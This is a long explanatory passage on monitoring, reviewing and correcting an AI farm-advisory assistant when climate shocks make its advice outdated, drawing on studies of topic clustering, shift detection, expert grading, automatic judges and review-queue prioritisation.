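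1. A language model splits each chat into separate concerns. A customer whose machine has crashed and who can't reach her stored files has two.
2. The system deletes repetitions within a chat but keeps the same concern when different customers raise it, so that a common problem still counts as common.
3. A language model assigns each concern to one of seven service groups, such as networking or billing.
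4. Another model turns the concern into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program shortens these lists and finds the places where many concerns lie close together. A language model gives each cluster a title.
5. When a new concern arrives, the system shortlists the five clusters whose centres are most similar to it. A language model then picks one or rejects them all.
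6. Rejected concerns wait in a pool. Once the pool holds at least ten similar ones, they can form a new cluster.

Pattnayak and colleagues built the first clusters from 90,048 chats held between April and September 2024, which contained about 148,200 concerns. They then added 400 to 500 chats a day for 90 days. Of the clusters labelled "emerging", 68% became established topics within 30 days. The system also split clusters that had grown too broad, 61 times by one count in the paper and 46 by another.

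The main measure was the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and well separated. The system scored 0.72, compared with 0.28 for a simpler method. The score does not measure whether the groups match real problems or whether staff learned of a problem sooner. In a manual check of 600 concerns, about 8% were in the wrong service group, mostly because the customer had been vague. The system handles only English.

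This method appeals to a farm service because it is fast. A caterpillar question that ten farmers ask each day could fill the pool in one day, whereas with 400 random reviews it would take more than a week to reach a 95% chance of including one. But the program only counts questions. A question about when to plant beans joins the same cluster in a late-rain year as in any other, so the method does not detect concept shift.

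Oracle's rule for removing clusters would also need to change. A cluster becomes a candidate for archiving when it holds fewer than about ten concerns and has received no new ones for 30 days. But farm questions can disappear for most of a year, and the service might need a small cluster about locusts when the locusts return.

*LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (Embar, Mehlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for telephone support at Cisco. The system reduces each call to one short statement of why the customer rang, then groups these statements into clusters. When a small cluster keeps growing until it resembles the large ones, the system treats it as a new trend. Statements that fit nowhere go into an outlier cluster, whose growth is harder to interpret because its members may have nothing in common. The system therefore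 quickly clusters the outliers again and tracks the growth of the resulting groups.

Embar and colleagues tested the summaries and clusters on about 2,000 calls to a shipping company and 3,000 to an IT help desk. They had trained a small model on 750 invented calls, and its clusters had labels that matched their contents slightly better than the labels of clusters based on GPT-3.5's summaries. The small model scored about 83 out of 100, compared with 81 or 82 for GPT-3.5. These scores don't measure how soon anyone noticed a trend.

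Longer summaries often gave several reasons for one call and led to vague clusters. Embar and colleagues also warn that a request to opt out of overdraft insurance looks similar to the label "Overdraft Insurance Enrolment", although it means the opposite. Similarly, a program might group a farmer waiting for rain before planting with one waiting for the rain to stop.

### Betting that nothing has changed

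When a cluster grows, somebody still has to decide whether the growth is more than chance. An ordinary statistical test is unreliable if staff repeat it every day. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily checks is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

It also has to measure something chosen in advance. A count of messages that mention flooding will detect a flood quickly but miss a caterpillar. A general measure of how unusual messages are might detect either, but more slowly. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that can change what it measures as messages arrive and still limit false alarms.

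The method uses imaginary money to measure the evidence that something has changed. It starts with a calibration set, a collection of messages from a normal period. Before each new message arrives, a program chooses a scoring rule that it expects to give higher scores since the change, if there has been one. It can use every earlier message in the stream to choose the rule, but not the calibration set or the message it is about to score. The return on the bet is the new message's score minus the average score in the calibration set. If M is the money held, λ the size of the bet and r the return, then

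new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr).

Suppose the rule gives 1 to a message that mentions flooding and 0 to any other, and that 10% of the calibration messages mention it. With λ = 0.5, a message about flooding multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 1.45. Any other message multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.95. If 10% of new messages still mention flooding, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 1. If the share has risen to 40%, the average is 1.15, and the money grows quickly. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches a set threshold.

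Constant checking does no harm because every bet is fair as long as nothing has changed, so no way of choosing bets from past messages can produce an expected profit. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that a single stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts and however often anyone looks.

If the monitor has been running for months, most of a single stake may be gone by the time a real change comes, so the formula adds a fresh 1 before every message. The expected total can then grow even when the messages haven't changed, but by no more than 1 per message. If the monitor stops after an average of 500 messages, the expected total at that point is at most 500. An alarm that sounds only when the total reaches 1,000 must therefore run for at least 1,000 messages, on average, before a false alarm.

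The guarantee therefore applies to the average wait for a false alarm, and a monitor that runs long enough can still give one. At 10,000 messages a day, a threshold of 1,000 would allow up to about ten false alarms daily. To guarantee an average wait of at least a month, the service would need a threshold of about 300,000, or it could monitor only a small random sample of messages.

The mathematics also requires the exact value of the normal average. In practice the program estimates it from the calibration set, and Zhou and colleagues prove only that the guarantee holds as that set becomes very large. In their experiments, sets of just 30 messages kept false alarms under control.

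The researchers tested several versions of the program on three kinds of data. One version compared embeddings. Another had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about how the messages might have changed, and a third combined both methods.

- In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned the restaurant's ambience from 52% to 88%. The version with yes-or-no questions was the fastest. It soon arrived at a question about ambience, and was only slightly slower than a monitor that had been given the true direction of the change.
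- In bird photographs, they raised the share with yellow bills from 17% to 64% and, in separate streams, the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The combined version was the fastest in both.
- At the University of California, San Francisco, they used clinical notes drafted by an AI system, together with doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known software update. The combined version and the one using embeddings were the fastest.

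In all three, the programs that adapted as they went detected the change sooner than most or all of the monitors with a fixed measure. On the restaurant reviews, even a fixed monitor based on a written description of ambience was surprisingly slow, so knowing what to look for does not fully explain the advantage.

The changes in the reviews and photographs were large. A rise in drought and flood questions from 0.5% to 20% of traffic is similar in size, but a new question that makes up 0.1% is much smaller, and clustering is better suited to finding it. The method also assumes that messages are independent and that normal traffic doesn't vary. Farm traffic breaks both assumptions, since one person may send several related questions and the questions change with the season. In Kenya, questions to FarmerChat about pests and diseases surged in March and April 2024, at the peak of the growing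 season. A monitor calibrated in January would probably have raised an alarm, and there was no earlier March to compare with because the service had opened only the previous October.

An alarm doesn't mean that anything is wrong. The update in San Francisco made the draft notes shorter and better organised, and many of the doctors liked it. But the test suggests a way to monitor for concept shift. The stream included doctors' corrections as well as the drafts, so a change in what doctors corrected could contribute to an alarm. A farm service could monitor its reviewers' corrections in the same way. If agronomists suddenly began changing "plant now" to "wait", their corrections would shift even though the farmers' questions had not.

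### What users notice and language models miss

Zhou and colleagues say that the most common way to monitor an assistant is to score its answers, often with another language model. Using a model is much cheaper than employing agronomists, but it can miss the same things the assistant misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested how serious this problem is.

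The researchers took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, with answers from a strong OpenAI model. A second model made four faulty versions of each answer, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. Each of the 2,000 faulty answers came with simulated feedback explaining how to fix it. The second model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with and without that feedback. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, in which users had rephrased a question, objected or corrected the assistant.

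| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, inserted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the small model's results for inserted errors as 49% and 81%, but the gain is about as large. Even when the models were told only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down conveys, the large model fixed 3 percentage points more of the errors and the small model fixed 10 points more.

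The researchers then looked at the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions, with ties allowed. For the large model, it preferred the correct revision in 55% of cases with inserted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. For the small model, the figures were 81% and 54%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback led to more substantive changes, while the judge tended to favour stylistic improvements.

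The results for inserted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. For inserted errors, human checks agreed well with the automatic decisions about whether an error had been fixed (a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For real conversations, the score was only 0.24. Real feedback also needed heavy filtering, because the sorting program classified less than half of it as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan.

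Farm services can use the method without adding a feedback button, because it draws on feedback already in the conversations. A farmer who replies that her field is under water supplies a fact that neither the assistant nor a judge model could have known. A service that only uses a model to score answers may discard such reports. However, the experiment covered errors that users could spot, and farmers usually can't spot a wrong planting date.

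### Who is never heard

Logs contain only the questions that people send, and some people send many more than others. In FarmerChat's Kenyan data, 35% of users sent nearly 80% of the questions. If the hypothetical service had the same pattern, about 320 of its 400 random reviews would concern those users and about 80 would concern the other 65%. Some frequent users are extension officers or lead farmers who ask on behalf of their neighbours, so their questions represent more people than the number of users. Reviewers should still also sample users, reading one answer for each, to learn how well the service works for an ordinary farmer.

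The largest gap may be between men and women. iShamba, a private Kenyan service, gives more than 550,000 farmers advice by text message, voice and WhatsApp. In *Leveraging AI for Inclusive Climate Services in Kenya (and Beyond)*, Ng’ang’a and Grossi (2025) analysed five years of women's text questions before an AI version was designed. Only 15% of iShamba's users were women, though according to the presentation women do most of Kenya's farm work.

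Women's messages were often shorter than five words. Many mixed languages or gave quantities in local measures such as the debe and gorogoro, which were not always interpreted correctly. Questions in languages other than English often received shorter and less informative answers. Staff were also more likely to refer women's questions to other officers or vets, so the farmer might have to travel, pay fees and wait while her losses grew. The presentation gives no referral rates and its data set contains only women's questions, so how much women's referral rates differed from men's is unclear.

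Cleaning the data can easily hide users whom an assistant serves badly. Ng'ang'a and Grossi started with over 9,000 questions and kept 2,792 after removing test entries, duplicates, one-word messages and messages that were not in English. These steps are ordinary in text analysis, but an assistant is likely to handle one-word messages and messages in Kiswahili badly. The duplicates were also informative, because women often repeated a question, such as how to control fall armyworm, when the service had not answered or had misunderstood it. A team that deletes duplicates before clustering should therefore keep a count of them.

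Reserving some reviews for women's questions helps with the imbalance. Suppose women send 15% of the questions and 2% of theirs concern kitchen gardens, which men never ask about. The topic makes up 0.3% of all traffic, so 400 random reviews in a day have a 70% chance of including it. If the team instead reviews 200 questions drawn only from women, the chance is 98%. To estimate overall accuracy, the team has to give these reviews less weight, as with the disliked answers.

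Another way to reach quiet users is to call them. Digital Green began telephone surveys of FarmerChat's Kenyan users in August 2024, with 20 people in each of the first two rounds, half of them women. The early rounds included only people who had asked a question in the previous month, which left out anyone who had given up on the service before then. 60 Decibels later surveyed 450 Kenyan users about their experience. A call some weeks after the advice would also be a rare chance to ask how the crop did.

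Even a survey of former users misses women who have never had a phone. According to Ng’ang’a and Grossi, women in the counties they studied rely on group training and on what other farmers tell them. In October 2025, their team was holding workshops on AI advice with 120 farmers, 80 of them women, in Meru, Kiambu, Kakamega and Nakuru. The questions farmers ask at such meetings will reach the assistant's reviewers only if somebody there writes them down.

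## How reviewers judge an answer when conditions are unfamiliar

A flagged answer may not be wrong, and in an unusual season the reviewer may not be sure whether it is. An agronomist who reads "plant your beans now" in a log from late October can't judge the advice until she knows where the farmer lives and what recent rainfall there has been like.

### What a review should record

If a reviewer only marks the answer to the Embu farmer "wrong", the team can't tell what to fix, and next year nobody will know whether the judgement still holds. A fuller record of this invented case would take the reviewer a few minutes longer.

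| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Error | The assistant told the farmer to plant now; she should wait until the heavy rain eases |
| Cause | A planting calendar that assumes ordinary rains |
| Possible harm | The seed rots or washes away, and she can't afford more |
| Place and date | Embu County, 26 October 2026 |
| Conditions | Three weeks of heavy rain forecast; beans not yet planted |
| Check again | When the forecast changes |

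The place, date and conditions matter because the advice to wait can also go out of date. In a year of light rain, a farmer who waits may miss the only moisture her beans will get. If the team stores only "tell bean growers in Embu to wait", the assistant will keep giving that advice in years when it is wrong.

Reviewers also need separate labels for four kinds of fault, because each has a different remedy.

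- A wrong answer would be wrong in any season. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, give the example of an assistant that recommends 5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water when the right dose is 0.5 ml.
- An incomplete answer leaves out something the farmer needs, such as how many days she must wait between spraying her rice and harvesting it.
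- An unusable answer may be correct, but the farmer can't afford it, understand it or find it. Kpodo and colleagues, in *Beyond the model*, describe an app from Precision Development, an organisation that advises farmers by phone. Many users tapped the text labels for temperature, price and language when only the icons worked.
- An outdated answer was right when somebody wrote it and is wrong under present conditions.

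An agronomist can tell a wrong answer from an outdated one by asking whether it would have been right in an ordinary year. The team should delete a wrong dose, but an outdated planting date only needs a note saying which seasons it suits.

### Grading an answer fact by fact

A single grade for a whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong. Singh and colleagues, who all work for Digital Green, use a four-step method that grades each fact in an answer separately.

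1. A program groups farmers' questions by similarity. The most common 20% or so of question types account for 70% of the volume, and reviewers start with those.
2. Four experts with five to ten years' experience score the assistant's answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance. They mark the passages that need correcting and rewrite the answer. The rewritten version is the golden answer.
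3. A language model splits each golden answer into single facts, such as "apply the first dose of urea 21 days after transplanting". It merges facts that differ only in wording and looks for contradictions, and experts review the serious ones.
4. To grade a new answer, a language model splits that into facts as well and matches them to the golden ones.

The study drew 110,723 facts, about nine per answer, from 11,966 golden answers about farming in the Indian state of Bihar. Recall is the share of golden facts that appear in the new answer, so it measures completeness. Precision is the share of the new answer's facts that appear among the golden ones. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

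A golden answer to the Embu question might contain five facts: wait until the heavy rain eases, and four others about spacing, depth, seed and fertiliser. An assistant might get those four right, add a sound tip about weeding, and tell the farmer to plant now. Four of its six facts match the golden answer, so recall is 4/5 (80%), precision is 4/6 (67%) and F1 is 73%. No model in the study had an F1 that high, yet a farmer who followed this advice would lose her seed. Singh and colleagues therefore run a separate check for contradictions in doses, timing and dos and don'ts. That check would catch "plant now", but only if someone had already updated the golden answer.

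### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers fine-tuned several models to list the golden facts for a question. They trained on 9,572 of the expert-checked questions and kept 1,197 for the final test. They also tried a larger training set of about 130,000 examples, mostly from documents, video transcripts, web searches and other models.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, not fine-tuned | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
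| GPT-4o Mini, expert answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, larger mixed set | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o, expert answers | 51.1% | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, larger mixed set | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, not fine-tuned | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, expert answers | 15.1% | 84.3% | 25.6% |

On average, fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini on expert answers raised the number of golden facts it covered from between two and three out of nine to between four and five. Nearly half of the facts it then stated were not on the golden list, but they may still be true, because the list contains only what the expert thought to write. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, had high precision because it said very little.

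Adding unchecked material did not consistently help. GPT-4o Mini's F1 was 45.5% with a mixed set of about 42,000 examples but 33.0% with about 62,000, which was worse than with no fine-tuning. It took ten times as much mixed data to match the expert answers.

Singh and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they consider a missing safety precaution or dose more dangerous than a slightly inaccurate extra detail. That is plausible for pesticides but less convincing for planting dates, since a farmer may act on a wrong date but can ask a neighbour if the answer gives none.

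Agronomists compared GPT-4o Mini's answers before and after fine-tuning without knowing which was which, and preferred the fine-tuned version in 203 of 308 cases (66%). They had to choose one even if both seemed equal, and only one expert judged each pair. In a check of 200 pesticide questions, contradictions fell from about six to about three, but these counts are too small to establish an improvement.

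Two general-purpose measures showed the opposite result, with lower scores after fine-tuning. The score for checking facts against Wikipedia fell from 0.72 to 0.68, and the score for checking answers against retrieved passages fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Singh and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia lacks specialised farm knowledge, though they concede that the fine-tuned model may also make claims that are harder to verify. If the choice of reference can reverse a result in normal conditions, golden answers written for ordinary rains are a risky reference during a drought. The researchers acknowledge that their system doesn't track how current its facts are and that shifting rainfall makes old planting calendars invalid.

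Timing was already a weak point, with an average F1 of 44.6% for harvest timing, compared with 61.1% for irrigation, and 22.7% for the harvest timing of vegetables. The best harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market, which a fixed list of facts can't capture well. The fact-matching instructions are also loose about dates. They give "Sow wheat in November" and "Plant wheat during late autumn" as an example of a match, which is reasonable in most years but could hide a difference of two or three weeks that matters when the season is late.

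### Agronomists' ratings in the AIEP initiative

The AIEP initiative, whose five groups built prototype assistants for Kenya and Bihar, made a much smaller set of golden answers. Agronomists chose some of the 114 questions themselves, drew the rest from common topics among 28,896 users' questions, and wrote the answers. The initiative has not published the set because developers might train models on it, which would spoil the test.

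Collis and colleagues asked several language models the questions and had agronomists rate the replies for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. The ratings were very high, with no statistically significant differences between models. The models may still have differed in quality. If each reply were either right or wrong and two models were right about 90% of the time, their scores on 114 questions would have to differ by roughly eight percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

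The agronomists also found it hard to write difficult questions with one right answer, because the answer often depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied, and what she can buy. High ratings on questions that avoid this problem are weak evidence of how well the assistant would answer during a flood, when the right answer depends almost entirely on the farmer's circumstances.

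### Do experts know, and do they agree?

Expert review keeps an assistant current only if experts know the new conditions, agree on the right answer, see the cases that matter, and answer in time. The farmer gets a correction only if all four are true for that error. If each were true for 80% of errors, independently of the others, review would correct only 41% (0.8^4).

Neither Digital Green nor the AIEP initiative reports testing how well its agronomists judge answers for an abnormal season. If the rains fail in one year out of ten, a reviewer with five years' experience has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of never having worked through such a year, and one with ten years' experience has a 35% chance. If an El Niño were stronger than any since 1950, no reviewer would have worked through one like it.

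Expertise is still very useful when conditions are unfamiliar. An agronomist who has never seen a season this wet knows why beans rot in waterlogged soil and can reason from that. But she may lack local information. Singh and colleagues found that basic principles, such as the ratio of nutrients a crop needs, hold across countries, but that advice on pests, approved pesticides and planting calendars needs regional experts. Their reviewers worked in Bihar, though some took part remotely. A remote reviewer needs to see this week's rainfall, seed stocks and field officers' reports beside each answer, and the review form should let her write "I don't know".

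Digital Green had two people independently score 20% of its answers, and sent those whose scores differed by more than one point to a senior agronomist. Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on timing and on the choice between organic and chemical methods. Digital Green's paper gives no agreement rate for timing, the subject that a climate shock disrupts most.

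Even 90% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because some agreement arises by chance. If two reviewers each marked nine out of ten answers as right at random, without reading them, they would agree about 82% of the time. Experts can also make the same mistake, for instance if both learned the same planting calendar. When two agronomists disagree about a planting date, they may have different districts in mind, so it's better to ask what conditions each assumed before deciding who is right. Disagreement among customer-support agents raises similar problems when developers use their judgements for training.

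### Criteria that change during grading

A reviewer's judgments may also change from one week to the next. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine developers use a tool to grade the names a model picked out from tweets. The tool turned their grades into automatic checks.

The developers added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't imagined, and they reinterpreted old ones. Two developers had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more output they wanted to accept answers in which most names were. Another twice gave a bad grade to output they thought acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because the developers were adapting them to whatever the model produced. People may therefore have to grade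 again when the output changes.

In a later study with real experts, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services, and also tested five language models. All of them wrote criteria after reading only the question, then revised them after seeing three answers. The experts used their professional knowledge most before they saw any answers. For example, dietitians set exact limits for added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. Once they had seen the answers, all the groups' criteria converged on features of those answers.

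Some of this change is learning, but some may be reviewers lowering their standards to fit what the assistant can do. Szymanski and colleagues warn that language models left to write criteria alone may overfit to flawed answers. An agronomist who reads a fluent paragraph about planting dates could make the same mistake and forget to ask about drainage. A team that only watches for new mistakes afterward would miss that omission. One quick safeguard is for her to list what a good answer must contain before she opens the assistant's reply.

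*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of one development team at work. Experts made their criteria more descriptive when they first reviewed the rubric. In a separate step, they compared chatbot answers with an automatic judge's ratings and disagreed with some of them. Looking at real answers exposed those disagreements, so it is probably best to write criteria first, then revise them and record the reason for each change.

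To check for drift in reviewers' standards, Digital Green puts old answers back in the queue, where they make up 10% of the work. If a reviewer scores the same answer differently the second time, her standards may have changed. A climate shock makes this check less reliable, because she may rightly mark down a planting date that she approved last year. The team can avoid the problem by repeating answers that don't depend on the weather, such as pesticide doses, or by showing her the conditions that applied the first time.

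### Which cases experts see, and what automatic judges miss

Singh and colleagues choose questions for review if they are frequent, new or ambiguous, if the model had low confidence in its answer, or if reviewers flagged them in earlier rounds. These rules would select questions about a new caterpillar, but they could miss an old planting question whose answer reviewers approved last season and which the assistant still answers confidently. An answer should also go back to a reviewer when the weather departs from the conditions in its review record.

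Teams often use a language model as a judge to choose which answers experts should read. Such judges do well at checking facts against a list that an expert has just written. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy and online safety, an automatic judge's scores correlated with researchers' scores at 0.96 on factual criteria (1 would be perfect) and 0.78 on how well the answer delivered the advice. The researchers had refined the criteria until the match stopped improving. On the AIEP farm questions, the judge's scores had only low to medium correlations with agronomists' scores, although Collis and colleagues still consider the judge useful for a broad assessment.

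Judging is harder after a climate shock because the standard may reverse from "plant now" to "wait". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a similar reversal with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with grading criteria. The researchers kept each answer the same and reversed the criterion, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict. The judge did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and people checked them only informally, so poor reversals may explain some failures. Even so, a team that gives its judge a new rule about planting should test whether the judge applies it.

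*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which describes recommendations on the Chinese shopping app Taobao, gives the most direct account of automated judges going out of date. It says a fixed judge becomes less reliable as shoppers' habits, products and the company's own standards change, but it doesn't measure the decline. Taobao has experts grade recent output at each major update and retrains the judge if it no longer matches their grades. Training on human judgements had raised the judge's accuracy from 57% to 90% on one task and from 68% to 77% on another.

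A team that knows how often its judge errs can correct the judge's totals, but the usual corrections can fail during a shock. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of right ones. Before the shock, 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The judge flags 80 of these and 90 right answers, so 47% of flagged answers and 2.4% of unflagged answers are wrong.

During the shock, 400 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 320 of them along with 60 right ones. If the team assumes that 47% of flagged answers and 2.4% of unflagged answers are wrong, as before the shock, it will estimate 194 errors, less than half the true number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the chance that a flagged answer is wrong depends on how common wrong answers are. A better method uses two rates that don't depend on this: the catch rate, which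 is the share of wrong answers the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers it flags. The team subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of all answers flagged, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (38% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%), or 40%, which is the true error rate.

But this method works only if the judge still catches 80% of the errors. If most of the new errors come from a planting calendar that the judge also relies on, it may catch only 20%. It then flags 80 wrong answers and 60 right ones, and the formula gives (14% − 10%) ÷ 70%, or about 6%. The team would conclude that the assistant had become more accurate than before the drought, even though 40% of its answers were now wrong.

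Rewriting the judge's instructions doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when a model clarified grading criteria without human grades to guide it, judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a study of grading long research reports, judges agreed more with human graders when human-written criteria included short examples. Agreement fell by 15–20% when a model expanded the same criteria. A farm team would do better to have an agronomist write two lines and an example from this week, then grade a fresh sample by hand to see what the judge misses.

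### A queue longer than the planting season

The fourth premise is that experts answer in time. If the hypothetical service can normally resolve 100 flags a day and a flood raises the number of new flags to 250 a day, the queue grows by 150 a day. After two weeks it holds 2,100 flags, and a new flag will wait 21 days.

The service falls behind well before then. If staff work in order of arrival, they finish the flags from day t on about day 2.5t, because 250 flags arrive each day and they can review only 100. In a three-week planting window that opens with the flood, any flag raised after the eighth day is answered after the window closes. The delay also continues after the surge ends. If new flags drop to 50 a day after two weeks, the team can review only 50 old ones a day and needs another 42 days to clear the queue.

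The first remedy is to group the flags. Many of the 250 will concern the same answer, and one review of the bean calendar settles all the flags about it. If grouping leaves 80 separate problems a day, and each takes no longer to review than a single flag, the team can keep up. If there are still more problems than the team can handle, it has to decide which to review first.

### Which flag to review first

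Suppose farmers lose an amount L for each day a problem goes uncorrected, and the team needs t hours to review it. If the team reviews problem A before problem B, then B waits an extra t(A) hours, which adds a loss proportional to t(A) × L(B). Reviewing B first adds a loss proportional to t(B) × L(A). Reviewing A first is therefore better when L(A) ÷ t(A) is larger than L(B) ÷ t(B), so the team should review problems in descending order of L ÷ t.

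The daily loss can be estimated as

The expected daily loss that farmers can't undo, L, is the number of farmers who receive the answer each day, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong, the loss per farmer if it is wrong, and the share of that loss that a farmer can't undo.

The table applies this to four invented problems.

| Problem | Farmers a day | Chance wrong | Loss each | Can't be undone | Hours | L ÷ t |
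|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean planting date in heavy rain | 300 | 80% | $15 | 90% | 2 | 1,620 |
| Pesticide dose ten times too strong | 2 | 90% | $300 | 100% | 0.5 | 1,080 |
| Yesterday's market price | 500 | 90% | $1 | 20% | 0.25 | 360 |
| Bean variety that has sold out | 60 | 70% | $4 | 30% | 1 | 50 |

The market price problem affects the most farmers but ranks third, because most of them can check the price before they sell. The pesticide problem affects two people a day and ranks second. These figures are guesses, and a reviewer under pressure won't calculate them for each flag. Rating frequency, harm and reversibility as low, medium or high would usually be enough to sort the queue.

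The rule has two gaps. First, it puts a price on everything, including a farmer's health. Digital Green excludes any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or omits a required safety instruction, and a service could likewise move every flag about possible injury to the front of the review queue. Second, the rule counts every day of delay the same, but a planting decision has a deadline. If a two-hour review can't finish before that deadline, the team should spend those hours elsewhere and keep the flag for the next late or flooded season.

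Singh and colleagues include frequency in their selection rules, but not the size of the loss or whether the farmer can reverse it. Frequency is a sensible guide for building a training set over many months, which was their aim. During a surge, selecting by frequency would put the market price first.

### What to tell the farmer in the meantime

Until a reviewer reaches the problem, the assistant has to answer the next 300 bean growers. It could answer provisionally, telling them that the season is unusual, that agronomists are checking the planting advice, and what to do until a stated date.

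Advice to wait can also cost the farmer money if the soil is ready. Suppose a failed planting costs $15 in seed and an unnecessary week's wait costs $5 in lost yield. If p is the chance that planting now will fail, waiting is better when p × 15 is larger than (1 − p) × 5, or when p is above 25%. So an agronomist who thinks planting will probably succeed might still advise a short wait. If an unnecessary wait also cost $15, waiting would be better only if planting were more likely to fail than succeed. The farmer may know these costs better than the service does, so the assistant can also explain the risk and mention the option of planting only part of the field.

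The other option is to refer the farmer to a person. Singh and colleagues recommend that assistants mark uncertain answers and pass them to an expert, but experts are scarce. Collis and colleagues cite ratios of one extension officer to 1,000 farmers in Kenya and fewer than one to 750 in India. If an assistant refers 200 of an officer's 1,000 farmers during a two-week flood, the officer gets 20 extra calls each working day. iShamba's users in Kenya found that a referral can also mean travel, fees and days of waiting for the farmer.

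Referral is therefore a poor way to handle 300 copies of the same question, which one reviewed answer could settle. It makes more sense when the answer depends on something an officer has to see, such as whether a particular field has drained. The officer should send her answer to the review team with the place, date and conditions, because a neighbouring farmer may soon ask the assistant the same thing.

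## Correcting the documents, instructions and rules an assistant works from

An agronomist's correction helps the next farmer only if somebody changes the material the assistant reads or how it uses that material. The change also has to address the cause of the error. If the assistant already has a good guide to late planting but never finds it, somebody could spend a week writing a second guide without improving the assistant's answers.

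### Tracing one answer about late planting

Suppose the bean farmer in Embu waits out the October downpour. The rain eases in mid-November, and on the 16th she asks whether it's too late to plant beans. The assistant says it is and tells her to wait for the rains in March. An agronomist marks this as wrong because, in this invented case, forecasters expect rain until the end of January, so a variety that matures in 70 days still has time.

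The team starts from the trace, a record of what each part of the assistant received and passed on.

1. The question. The transcript and translation both read "Is it too late to plant beans?", and the system has recorded her county correctly.
2. The collection. A member of staff searches the documents by hand and finds a two-page guide to late planting that recommends quick-maturing beans, so no document is missing.
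3. The search. The log lists 50 passages that the search program found. The guide is in 14th place.
4. The selection. The system gives the model only the first ten passages. The top one is the ordinary planting calendar, which says to plant beans by the end of October. The model never received the guide.
5. A rerun with the guide. The team adds the guide by hand and asks the question again. The assistant still tells her to wait.
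6. The instructions. One from 26 October reads "Tell bean growers in Embu to wait". A hurried editor had left out the condition about heavy rain. The team switches it off, and with the guide still in place the assistant gives the right answer.

If the last step had failed, the remaining suspect would have been the model's reasoning.

Neither repair would have worked alone. The instruction overrode the guide, and without the guide the assistant would have relied on the calendar. A team that tried each repair separately and undid it when the answer stayed wrong would have mistakenly ruled out both causes. It's safer to keep any correct change and continue down the list.

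One good rerun is also weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the faulty version answers correctly one time in three, it would get five reruns in a row right only 0.4% of the time.

### Five faults and their repairs

The times in this table are rough estimates for a small team, and exclude testing.

| Fault | Repair | Time | Reach | Main risk |
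|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Write one or obtain it | Days to weeks | All questions on the topic | The new text is wrong or contradicts an old one |
| Document not found | Add the words farmers use; improve how the system rewords questions | Hours | Questions with similar wording | The document turns up where it doesn't belong |
| Wrong passage chosen | Label passages by crop, place and season; retrain the ranking program | Hours for labels, days for retraining | Many searches | Other questions get worse passages |
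| Wrong instruction | Edit or remove it | Minutes | Every answer it applies to | It spoils answers nobody was checking |
| Wrong reasoning from good evidence | Add a worked example, move the step into ordinary code, or retrain the model | Hours to weeks | All questions that need the same reasoning | The model copies the example where it doesn't fit |

Changing an assistant's instructions is a poor substitute for adding a missing document, though it is tempting in an emergency because it is the quickest change to make. For example, the instruction "Give good advice on late planting" doesn't include which beans mature in 70 days.

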